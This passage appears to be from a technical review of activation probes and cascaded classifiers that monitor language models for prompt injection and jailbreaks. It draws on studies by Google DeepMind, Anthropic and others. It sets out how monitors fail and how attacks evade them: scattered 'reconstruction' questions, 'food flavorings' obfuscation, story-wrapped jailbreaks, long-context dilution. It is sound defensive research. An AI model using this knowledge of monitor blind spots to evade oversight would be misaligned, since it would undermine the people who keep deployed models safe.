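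A probe that reads during the reasoning can therefore use information that wasn't available earlier. Jia and colleagues tested this by comparing obedient and resistant runs from the same starting point, where a probe can do no better than chance (0.5). After 30% of the reasoning, a probe on Qwen3-8B scored 0.77 in banking and 0.82 in Slack, close to the estimated limits for any monitor at that stage. But in banking it still scored only 0.76 after 70%, when the estimated limit had risen to 0.90. On Qwen3-14B the probe was near chance at first (0.57) and reached only 0.72. These figures are also slightly inflated. Obedient runs tend to have longer reasoning, and cutting at 30% gives the probe a clue to the full length that a live monitor wouldn't have.

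The researchers found no reliable difference between probes and text classifiers over the first 20% of the reasoning in any of five settings, although they had predicted that probes would detect the agent's decision earlier. Simulating the agent's next actions worked better than either method. When GPT-5 judged the tool calls from the four continuations, without knowing which instruction the attacker had planted, it came within 0.04 of the limit every time. But each check requires several extra runs of the agent, and a safe copy of its environment if those runs go beyond one step.

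The best time to read the activations therefore depends on the purpose. A probe for exposure works best just before the model responds, which is also a good time for a warning because the agent may not yet have decided what to do. A probe for obedience can read at the same point if the agent doesn't reason first. If the agent does reason, the probe should keep reading as the reasoning continues.

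The prompt format can also produce an early signal. In Qwen3's normal format, the injection is close to the end of the prompt. Moving the list of tools to the end left a long stretch of text after the injection, and a probe could predict obedience from early in that stretch. The change also cut the agent's obedience rate in banking from 48% to 29%, so results from one format may not apply to another.

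Reasoning makes the labels less reliable too. Two runs of Qwen3-8B from the same starting point had the same outcome 99% of the time in the office application without reasoning, but only 68% of the time in the travel application with reasoning. Researchers usually label each attack from a single run, so even a perfect estimate of the agent's chance of obeying will sometimes look wrong. Jia and colleagues calculate that each travel task would need 11 runs for a majority vote to match the more likely outcome with 90% probability.

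### More encouraging results in other settings

Qin and colleagues had more success with BASIS, which predicts obedience from attention. For each attention head, it adds up the weight on the developer's instructions and the weight on the data, then calculates

ρ = instructions / (instructions + data)

A low ρ means the head gives most of its weight to the data, where the injection is. One linear probe uses these ratios to detect an injection. A second probe, trained only on attacks, predicts whether the model will obey the injection. BASIS blocks a request only if both probes' scores are above their thresholds.

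The researchers tested six open models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on classification, translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. The detection probe detected injections almost perfectly, but its score predicted obedience poorly, with an AUROC of 0.707. The obedience probe averaged 0.953. In the classification task described above, BASIS blocked at most 12.4% of the attacks that Qwen3-8B would have resisted, depending on the prompt, and at most 3.8% of all attacks got past it and succeeded. Translation was harder, with BASIS blocking an average of 31% of the attacks that the six models would have resisted.

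These conditions were easier than those an agent faces. The model gave one response and called no tools. Every attack asked for a set phrase, and the training and test attacks came from the same templates. The result still shows that a probe can separate the two kinds of attack when the outcome depends mainly on the prompt.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) reports an even higher score for a probe that detects attempts to extract passwords and keys. The probe measures how far a model's activations at the end of the prompt lie from their usual range on harmless prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, it separated extraction attempts from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.998. The labels appear to describe what the prompt asked for, whether or not the model leaked anything, so the score is evidence that the probe can detect an attempt, not that it can predict whether the model will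 obey. The paper also includes 50 synthetic conversations in which an attacker extracts a secret a little at a time. A separate counter, which did not use the probe, caught 90% of them by adding up the estimated leakage from each reply.

There is better evidence that activations can reveal an outcome several steps ahead, but it comes from agents that were not under attack. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which runs would fail in a crafting game and a simulated online shop. They ran three small open models 800 times in each environment and probed the activations at the end of each action. In the crafting game, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.86 after the first action. In the shop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.591 after the first action to 0.896 by the third.

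Ruan and colleagues used these scores to stop runs that were predicted to fail. They checked each run up to six times and set the thresholds so that about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded survived every check. This saved between 25% and 60% of the tokens the agents would have generated. An agent that has misunderstood its task may go on failing for many steps, so a probe can detect the problem over several steps, but an injected agent can do what the attacker wants in its next tool call. In Jia and colleagues' banking tests without reasoning, the agent obeyed in the same step that it read the injection in 29% of the runs where it obeyed at all.

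Probes trained on ordinary mistakes don't seem to offer a way around the problem. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes to predict wrong tool calls in unattacked AgentDojo runs, then tested them on attacked ones. Across three open models, the probes were weak even without an attack (AUROC 0.62 to 0.70), and performed about the same under prompt injection (0.64 to 0.70). The label also counts any departure from the reference answer as an error, so it doesn't distinguish obeying an attacker from entering the wrong date.

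A simple measure of the model's uncertainty about each token of its tool call scored higher than the probe, at 0.72 to 0.82 under injection, though the differences there weren't statistically significant. It also had the advantage of using the finished tool call, while the probe read the activations just before the call.

### Where the studies conflict

The credential probe's score can be near-perfect while scores for obedience are much lower because the labels differ, but that doesn't explain every conflict between the results. Qin and colleagues also trained a single probe to separate obeyed attacks from everything else. Similar mixed training worked very badly for Sinha on Qwen, but this probe reached 0.949 when tested on attacks alone, almost as good as Qin's two-probe system. Mixing in clean examples therefore doesn't always ruin a probe. Qin's probe had far more training examples and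 a simpler behaviour to predict, and either could account for the difference.

Results also differ between studies of the same model. BASIS predicted obedience on Qwen3-8B with an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the task, whereas Jia and colleagues' probes at the moment of reading never exceeded 0.80. Their lower scores likely come from the multi-step tasks in AgentDojo and a stricter test, which used user tasks absent from the training data. Timing can't explain the gap, because both studies probed the model before it responded.

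The type of model matters most when applying Sinha's results to newer agents. Sinha's models reasoned little and always picked their most likely next token, so the same prompt should lead to the same action, and one run is enough to label whether the model obeys. A reasoning agent may obey an injection on one run and resist it on the next. The scores of 0.85 to 0.91 when the model reads the injection are probably too optimistic for such an agent, particularly for attacks that pose as messages from the user, where reasoning changed Qwen3-8B's behaviour most.

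For now, predicted obedience is a weak basis for blocking on its own. Gao's probe also predicted obedience, and it flagged none of the successful attacks at the chosen threshold. An operator can instead warn the agent when a probe detects exposure to an injection, and use an action classifier to decide what to block. In Jia and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 identified calls that obeyed an injection with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, but only after the agent had written the call.

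## How can a probe find a few harmful lines in a very long session?

A probe can find a few harmful lines in a long session if the monitor uses the highest-scoring stretch of text instead of the average. A probe that scores every token produces 100,000 scores for a 100,000-token session, and the monitor must combine them into one verdict, a step called pooling. Averaging all the scores hides a short harmful passage among harmless text, while taking the single highest score raises more false alarms as the session grows. Google DeepMind largely avoided both problems by averaging the scores over short windows and taking the highest average.

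### Why an average misses a short passage

Let s_t be the score of token t before the sigmoid, so that a positive number counts towards "harmful" and a negative one towards "harmless". For a session of n tokens, the simplest pooled score is

mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose a request for attack code takes up 50 tokens that each score +4, and every other token scores −1. In a 100-token prompt, the mean score is (200 − 50)/100, or +1.5. In a 100,000-token session, it is (200 − 99,950)/100,000, or −0.9975. A harmless session would have a mean of −1, so the harmful passage raises the mean by only 0.0025. No threshold could reliably detect such a small change, because the means of real harmless sessions differ from one another by much more.

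Cunningham, Peng and colleagues ran into this problem in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, when they used probes to catch requests about biological weapons. Their mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, which used only about 0.6% as much compute as the main model. A running mean also reacts slowly during a live session. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracked probe scores through models' written reasoning and reports that the running mean became less responsive as the text grew. Using only the latest token's score was no better, because it changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next.

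A more flexible option is to let the probe learn which tokens matter. An attention probe computes a second number for each token, a_t, which sets how much that token counts:

attention score = Σ exp(a_t) · s_t / Σ exp(a_t)

This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a_t is 5 higher for the harmful tokens than for the rest, so each harmful token counts about 148 times as much. In the 100-token prompt, the harmful tokens get 99% of the weight and the score is +3.97. In the 100,000-token session, they get only 7% and the score falls to −0.65. A larger gap would fix this, but training on short prompts does little to produce one, because a gap of 5 already gives nearly perfect results there.

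Some evidence for this weakness also comes from outside DeepMind. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention pooling did about as well as a plain mean on short replies and much worse on long ones. The paper suggests a different cause: safety violations were rare in the training data, which gave the probe little help in learning where to attend.

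An attention probe at least needs little compute and memory to run on a growing session. Kramár and colleagues show that the monitor can keep just two numbers per set of weights, the weighted average so far (A) and the total weight so far (Z). When a new token arrives, Z increases by the token's weight, exp(a), and then A moves towards the new score by the fraction exp(a)/Z of the distance between them. The monitor can then discard the token's activations, so its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the session.

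### Why a plain maximum raises false alarms

The opposite approach is to take the highest score in the session:

maximum = max_t s_t

In the example above, this gives +4 for both the short prompt and the long session. But that example assumed that every harmless token scores exactly −1, and real scores vary. Suppose they follow a bell curve around −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is +3. A harmless token then has about a 0.003% chance of crossing the threshold. If the scores are independent, the chance that at least one of n harmless tokens does so is

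1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance for a single token. This comes to 0.3% for a 100-token prompt and 96% for a 100,000-token session. The operator could raise the threshold for long sessions, but would then miss attacks that score only moderately high.

Gao applies the same formula to repeated checks on an agent. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten independent checks and 64% over twenty. Scores within one session are rarely independent, because neighbouring text is often about the same thing. The true chance can therefore be lower than the formula gives, but it can't be lower than the rate for a single check.

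Many high scores on harmless text come from particular words. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) describe probes that flagged ordinary biology questions because a few technical terms dominated the result. They blame the pooling as well as the data, because the training data already included many harmless scientific conversations.

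Smoothing the scores before taking the maximum reduces the effect of a single word. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score with the average so far:

E_t = α · s_t + (1 − α) · E_{t−1}, with E₀ = 0
moving-average score = max_t E_t

They set α to 0.5. In the example, E_t rises from −1 to almost +4 within ten harmful tokens. Earlier scores also fade quickly, since the last three tokens carry 87.5% of the weight. If one stray word scored +9 in the middle of harmless text, E_t would jump to +4, about as high as it gets for the whole harmful passage. The original version limits this by passing each token's score through the sigmoid first, so no token can count for more than 1.

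A rolling mean gives equal weight to the last w tokens:

rolling-mean score = max_t (s_{t−w+1} + … + s_t) / w

This design comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, which used windows of 40 tokens. With 50-token windows, the harmful passage in the example scores +4 in both the short prompt and the long session, while the stray word raises its window's average only to −0.8. If the scores of harmless tokens vary independently, averaging 50 of them also reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.14, so a harmless window is very unlikely to reach a threshold of +3. But the window length has to suit the passage, which would score only −0.5 with 500-token windows.

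Kramár and colleagues developed two further designs. Both first pass each token's activations through a small neural network. MultiMax then uses several scoring rules, called heads, and adds up the highest score that each one gives to any token:

MultiMax score = Σ_h max_t s_t(h)

where s_t(h) is the score that head h gives to token t. Different heads can respond to different signs of harm, even when those signs are far apart in the session. But each extra head is another chance for a stray word to score highly.

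The other design combines rolling means with attention. Within each window of ten tokens, it computes a weighted average, and it then takes the highest:

rolling attention score = max_t [Σ exp(a_j) · s_j / Σ exp(a_j)], summing over j from t − 9 to t

The weights let one or two telling words dominate their window, and each word is weighted against only the nine other tokens in that window, however long the session is.

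A small independent test supports the idea behind MultiMax. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) hid personal data in documents of about 2,000 tokens and trained probes to tell which documents contained it. A mean-pooled probe was 72% accurate, while a MultiMax probe classified all 100 test documents correctly. Pooling may not explain the whole difference, because the mean-pooled probe read the model's last layer and the MultiMax probe read a middle one.

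### How Google DeepMind tested its probes

Kramár and colleagues wanted probes that could detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because they look much like ordinary security work. The harmless examples included questions a security student might well ask, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software.

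The probes read one layer halfway through the model. The small training set contained 1,928 attack prompts and 1,206 prompts from ordinary use, all short (under 10,000 tokens), and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation prompts. They set its threshold using short validation prompts.

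The test set differed from the training set in several ways. Its ordinary traffic came from a different Google product and was all coding requests. Some attacks began innocently and became malicious over several turns. Others used known jailbreaks or were rewritten as stories by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers made long prompts by adding whole code repositories to short requests until the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attack prompts, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They removed any long attack based on a request in the short training data, which left 436 of 2,147.

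The researchers ranked the designs by a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare in real use. A false alarm on a harmless security question counts less than half as much as a missed attack.

The table gives results for the main designs and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to classify the same text. One design came from AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that uses a language model to write and improve programs.

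| Method | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear) | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Moving average (linear) | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
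| MultiMax | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The mean-pooled probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, which shows the dilution problem on real data. The plain attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and raised no false alarms on long prompts, although the paper's text says that attention probes raise too many alarms on such prompts.

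The designs that rely on a maximum had the reverse problem of flagging too many harmless prompts. The moving average and MultiMax caught nearly every long attack, but they also flagged 14% and 8% of the harmless long prompts. A version of MultiMax with 20 heads flagged 82%. The threshold is probably part of the cause, because one that suits the highest score in a short prompt is too low for the highest score among 900,000 tokens. A separate threshold for long prompts might have fixed some of these designs.

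Of the hand-designed probes trained only on short prompts, rolling attention had the best balance between false alarms and missed attacks. It flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts and missed 3% of long attacks. When the researchers resampled their results, it beat plain attention more than 99% of the time but beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time, so neither of the top two is clearly better.

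In the paper's main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro have weighted errors of 2.04% and 2.21%, lower than the 2.50% for a rolling attention variant that the text says outperforms all the language models. Under an earlier weighting, reported in an appendix, missed attacks count one-fifth as much, and two of the rolling attention probes do outperform the language models. Which is better therefore depends on how much a missed attack matters to the operator. Under either weighting, the probes are cheaper to run by a factor of more than 10,000.

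The new designs also seem to do better only when the test texts differ in length from the training texts. On public classification datasets where the training and test texts were alike, an ordinary attention probe did about as well as the AlphaEvolve design and slightly better than rolling attention.

### When the evidence is spread out

Looking for the worst passage works less well when no single passage is clearly harmful. Rolling attention missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks, three times its miss rate for short attacks. The moving average missed only 5%, but it also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so it mostly reacted to the topic. Every published false-alarm rate in this test is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that the test included only 61 harmless conversations, so these rates are rough.

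One remedy is to add up weak evidence over time. *SafeDream* (2026) does this for slowly escalating jailbreaks with a statistical method from the 1950s called the cumulative sum:

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + r_t − κ)

Here r_t is the risk score for turn t, and κ is the average score in harmless conversations. The monitor raises an alarm when the total, G_t, reaches a set level. Suppose κ is −1 and every turn of an attack scores 0. The total then rises by 1 per turn and reaches 5 on the fifth turn, although no single turn would cross a threshold of +3. A long harmless conversation about security could reach a high total in the same way if its turns also scored above κ.

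For some targets, the whole conversation matters. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tried to identify conversations where a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Mean and attention pooling did better there than the maximum or the rolling mean, probably because the stakes often depend on context from the entire exchange. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) looked for false statements in long answers, and the maximum gave the best average results in all six test conditions. The maximum may suit this task because a false statement can be confined to one sentence.

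He and colleagues propose a compromise between averaging a probe's scores across the session and taking the maximum. Their probe averages scores over 16-token windows, then takes the mean of the eight highest window averages. The windows overlap, so all eight can come from a single stretch of 23 tokens. A high result therefore depends more on sustained evidence than on evidence from several places. They also penalise isolated spikes in harmless examples during training.

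He et al. compared the methods on conversations about chemical weapons, using a version of AUROC that gives most weight to low false-alarm rates. On Llama-3.1-8B, their probe scored 0.82, against 0.79 for the pooling method Anthropic developed for Constitutional Classifiers++ and 0.70 for DeepMind's rolling attention. These conversations averaged about 3,000 tokens, which is too short to test what rolling attention was designed for, so the result doesn't contradict the Gemini results. He et al. say their probe still gets worse in long expert conversations full of technical terms.

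### Better data or a better design

The Gemini study also found that more varied training data largely solved the length problem without a new design. Adding long prompts to the training data cut the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 88% to 1.3%, and its weighted error was the lowest of any probe.

The drawback was that training cost 22 times as much. If each activation held 4,096 numbers of two bytes, the stored activations for a single million-token prompt would take about eight gigabytes at one layer. The full set didn't fit in the memory of DeepMind's chips, so the researchers had to build a system to move data in and out during training. Rolling attention, trained only on short prompts, came within 0.3 percentage points of the same weighted error.

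But every design with a low weighted error still missed more than a fifth of the multi-turn test attacks. The probes had only 41 multi-turn attacks to learn from, and Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data. Training a probe from 100 random starts and choosing the best result typically lowered the weighted error by only 0.3 percentage points, while the gap between the mean-pooled probe and the best design was about 4 points.

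The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to search for probe designs automatically. Starting from a simple attention probe, it generated and tested about 2,500 variations, using the most successful as examples for the next round. They estimate that this closed about half the gap between the starting probe and a perfect one. An early design was essentially MultiMax with a learned weight for each head. The final design was more complicated and used both the highest and lowest value of each feature in the session.

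That estimate probably overstates the benefit. Some of the apparent progress came from lucky random starts, and the final designs improved less on the test set than expected from the search scores. The search also judged its candidates partly on long prompts that the hand-designed probes did not have. Kramár and colleagues doubt that these prompts affected the results much, because the designs found by the search also did well on a different model and different data.

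### Adding a language model for uncertain cases

Kramár and colleagues also paired their rolling attention probe with a prompted language model in a cascade. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies prompts that score in between.

At its best setting, this combination of the probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than either alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. It can beat Flash because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. Sending more prompts to Flash than this setting did made the results worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost more than Flash in the same role and gave no better results.

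The large saving is better supported than the small gain in accuracy, but both figures are uncertain. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The lower share fits the quoted saving better, because sending 8% of prompts would cost about one-twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, if those prompts were of average length. The error bars for most settings overlap, and the researchers picked the best setting from a curve they had drawn using the test data.

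### Jailbreaks and use in Gemini

The best probes missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash did. The researchers applied published jailbreak methods to their attack prompts to create about 17,000 test cases. Rolling attention missed 2.4% of these, and Flash missed 8.7%. The mean-pooled probe missed 70%, perhaps because many jailbreaks surround a request with extra text, which dilutes the probe's score. The AlphaEvolve design missed 11% despite its good weighted error.

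Attacks rewritten as stories were much harder to catch. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked each harmful request into a narrative, and a separate check confirmed that the answer was still as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training. Rolling attention missed 42% of these prompts, twice as many as Flash, which missed 21%. Some designs missed far fewer, but only by flagging a lot of harmless text.

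The researchers also tested a language model attacker that made up to ten attempts at each request and was told after each one whether it had got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. This worked no better than repeating the first attempt ten times. Using AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker's instructions raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. In an early run, AlphaEvolve produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, and these scored as successes because the scoring counted a missing response as a success. The researchers then changed the scoring to count a missing response as a failure.

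Google DeepMind used these findings when it added probes for cyberattack requests to the public versions of Gemini. The published error rates come from test sets, so they don't show how often the live system raises false alarms or misses attacks. The study also doesn't test the probes on indirect prompt injections, which may contain an instruction as ordinary as forwarding an email.

Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and they cite other work arguing that doing so may be impossible.

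## How are cheap probes combined with slower classifiers, and what does this save?

An operator can run a probe on everything and a slower classifier only on what the probe flags. Anthropic's version, which guards against jailbreaks, adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the company's earlier classifiers. However, the classifier never examines attacks that the probe misses. Few developers have published how much delay their monitors cause, but the available measurements suggest that a well-built probe slows a model by less than 4%.

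### The arithmetic of a cascade

The average cost of checking an item in a cascade is

average cost = probe cost + escalation rate × classifier cost

where the escalation rate is the share of items that the probe passes to the classifier. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which every cost is a share of the compute the monitored model uses. The probe costs 0.01%, the classifier costs 50%, and the probe escalates 2% of traffic. The average cost is 0.01% + 0.02 × 50%, or 1.01%. Running the classifier on everything would cost 50%, so the cascade is about fifty times cheaper. Almost all of the remaining cost comes from the classifier. A free probe would only reduce the total to 1%, while halving the escalation rate would reduce it to 0.51%.

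In the simplest cascade, the system stops an attack only if both the probe and the classifier flag it:

detection rate = share of attacks the probe flags × share of those the classifier also flags

If the probe flags 92% of attacks and the classifier flags 95% of the attacks it receives, the cascade stops 87.4%. A perfect classifier would raise this to 92% at most. To stop more, the operator has to lower the probe's threshold, which also sends more harmless traffic to the classifier. The table continues this invented example.

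| Traffic escalated | Attacks the probe flags | Average cost | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80% | 0.26% | 24.0% |
| 2% | 92% | 1.01% | 12.6% |
| 10% | 98% | 5.01% | 6.9% |
| All (no probe) | – | 50% | 5.0% |

Loosening the threshold at first stops many more attacks for little extra compute. Raising the escalated share from 0.5% to 2% adds less than one percentage point of compute and stops another 11% of attacks. Raising it from 10% to 100% adds 45 points of compute and stops another 2% of attacks.

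Tests of *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a monitor from Alibaba that reads a model's activations, show the detection ceiling. On a set of jailbreak prompts and replies, PGuard alone flagged 95.2% of the harmful items. Adding a text classifier that reasons before it judges left this figure unchanged, because the classifier reviewed only what PGuard had flagged. It did raise the share of flagged items that were really harmful from 95.2% to 98.3%. The test was small, since the published percentages fit a set with only 62 harmful items.

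The escalation rate, and therefore the cost, depends heavily on the traffic. PGuard flagged 0.215% of a model's replies to Alpaca, a set of simple instructions, so the classifier would have reviewed only about one reply in 465. On two smaller models, versions of PGuard flagged 0.14% to 0.24% of replies in Alpaca but 4.4% to 5.4% in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. An operator who budgeted for the classifier using Alpaca could pay 20 to 40 times as much on WildChat. The simple cost formula also assumes that escalated items are of average length. If long sessions trigger the probe more often, the classifier must process more text and the cost will be higher than the formula predicts.

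### Anthropic's study of cheap monitors

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested the components of such a cascade. Their starting point was that running Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of inference. They focused on classifying prompts, which contain most of the tokens a model processes.

They trained their monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous questions disguised in various ways, some of which did not appear in the training data, and 2,500 prompts that human testers had used against other classifiers. The researchers scored each monitor with a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, because a monitor with more false alarms would be little use on live traffic.

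The study included the mean-pooled and moving-average probes described in the previous section, as well as a suffix probe. The suffix probe ends the prompt with a question about whether the conversation contains harmful biological information, then reads the activations at the last token. The question leads the model to gather the relevant information in one place, but processing the extra words takes an estimated 3% of the model's compute.

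A fourth approach was to copy the model's final layer and retrain the copy as a classifier. The earlier layers stay the same and feed both versions. The original final layer still produces the reply while the copy judges the prompt, so the model's ordinary behaviour doesn't change.

For comparison, the researchers trained dedicated classifiers of several sizes. The moving-average and suffix probes performed about equally well, falling between classifiers that used 2% and 9% of the main model's compute. The paper's summary rounds this down, describing linear probes as comparable to a classifier 2% of the model's size. The retrained layer did slightly better than a classifier that used 25% of the main model's compute. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve results further.

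The compute savings are harder to determine than the detection results. Anthropic keeps the model's design confidential, so the paper's compute figures for the moving-average probe (0.1%) and the retrained layer (4.25%) are only illustrative. The 0.1% is probably too high, since the arithmetic in the first section gives a far lower figure for a linear probe.

The researchers then put each low-compute monitor in front of a classifier as large as the main model. With the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage, the two stages together used less than a tenth of the compute of the large classifier alone, with no significant loss of performance. When the whole system had to use less than 5% of the large classifier's compute, the moving-average probe was the best first stage.

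Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The two monitors made different mistakes, so the probe cleared many harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged, but few harmful ones. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that this may not hold against an attacker, who only has to find a prompt that reliably gets past the weaker monitor. Nobody had attacked these probes directly; the human testers had worked against a different generation of Claude and didn't know about the probes.

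### Why the classifier reads the whole exchange

Anthropic calls its jailbreak monitors Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", written rules about what the model may and may not help with. The first generation used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to compute costs and made the model refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries.

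In further testing, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found two kinds of attack that evade the pair of classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful question through something innocent, such as the functions in a computer program, and asks the model to assemble and answer it. The prompt classifier does not detect a harmful question in the pieces. In an obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, for example by referring to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The reply classifier cannot decode this because it never receives the prompt.

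Such attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. When the researchers applied two of them to graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that an attacker could find others that reduce accuracy less.

The researchers replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then the reply, in batches, as the model writes it. It can connect the "food flavorings" in the reply with the code set up in the prompt, and catch a scattered question once the model starts putting it together. They also dropped the separate reply classifier. This made the system simpler but about 50% more expensive, because a Haiku-sized model now read the replies instead of a smaller one.

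Cunningham, Wei and colleagues next built a cascade of two language models. A small one read every exchange and passed about 10% to another three times its size. If the larger model uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the small one uses a third of that, the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43 units. The small model accounts for 77% of that, the same share they report. Even a small language model takes a lot of compute when it has to read every exchange, so they replaced it with a probe.

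### Training a probe on unfinished replies

The probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one turns harmful afterwards. If every token counts equally in training, the probe sees that paragraph labeled harmful in one example and harmless in the other, so it learns to give the paragraph a score of about 0.5.

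The training method has two parts that deal with this. The first is smoothing. Training uses m_t, the rolling mean of the probe's scores (before the sigmoid) over the latest 16 tokens, so one odd word can't produce a high score by itself. The other part is a weighted loss, in which each position counts in proportion to the exponential of its smoothed score:

w_t = exp(m_t) / Σ exp(m_j)

loss = Σ w_t · cross-entropy(label, sigmoid(m_t))

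For example, a harmful reply simplified to three positions might have smoothed scores of −3, −2 and +3 (invented numbers), which give weights of 0.2%, 0.7% and 99.1%. The harmless opening has little weight in the loss, so training doesn't push its scores up. The weighted loss is 0.07, while a plain average over the three positions would give 1.74 and penalise the probe for correctly treating the opening as harmless.

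In a harmless reply with scores of −3, −2 and +1, the position scoring +1 gets 94% of the weight, so training concentrates on the probe's worst false alarm. This suits a live monitor, which may interrupt a reply because of a single high score at any position.

In deployment, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window, so the system needs to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

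Anthropic's linear probe reads the activations of every layer, joined into one long list. The researchers tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the thresholds so that each monitor would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, and versions that read fewer layers did worse. The full probe did better than the small language model it was meant to replace and almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is one reason not to let it refuse requests on its own.

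### How the two scores combine

In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe monitors every exchange. If its score goes above a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then bases its decision on both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This differs from the simple cascade, in which both monitors have to flag an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system blocks any escalated exchange with a final score above 0. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65 and the system blocks the reply, even though the classifier alone would have allowed it. If the probe gives −1, which might still be high enough for escalation, and the classifier gives +3, the final score is 0.8 and the system blocks that reply too. But the ceiling remains, because the classifier doesn't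 run on exchanges that the probe doesn't escalate.

Combining the scores helps because the two monitors tend to make different mistakes. On the jailbreak test set, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the smaller language model's scores did. Averaging the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores stopped more attacks than using either alone or averaging the scores of the two language models. Reusing the probe's score also requires no extra computation, since the system has already calculated it.

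The table compares the four designs. Compute is relative to Anthropic's rebuild of the first-generation system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
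| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe cut the cascade's compute by a factor of eight. In a month-long trial on production traffic, it escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. Since the probe itself uses almost no compute, the formula gives a total of 0.055 units per exchange, compared with 0.43 for the cascade of two language models. Most of the saving comes from no longer running a language model on every exchange, and the rest from sending fewer exchanges to the larger model.

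The paper reports an overall 40-fold reduction compared with the exchange classifier. A threefold saving came from a newer classifier and more efficient software, which Anthropic could have used without a cascade. The remaining saving is about 14-fold, compared with roughly 50-fold for the Gemini cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested.

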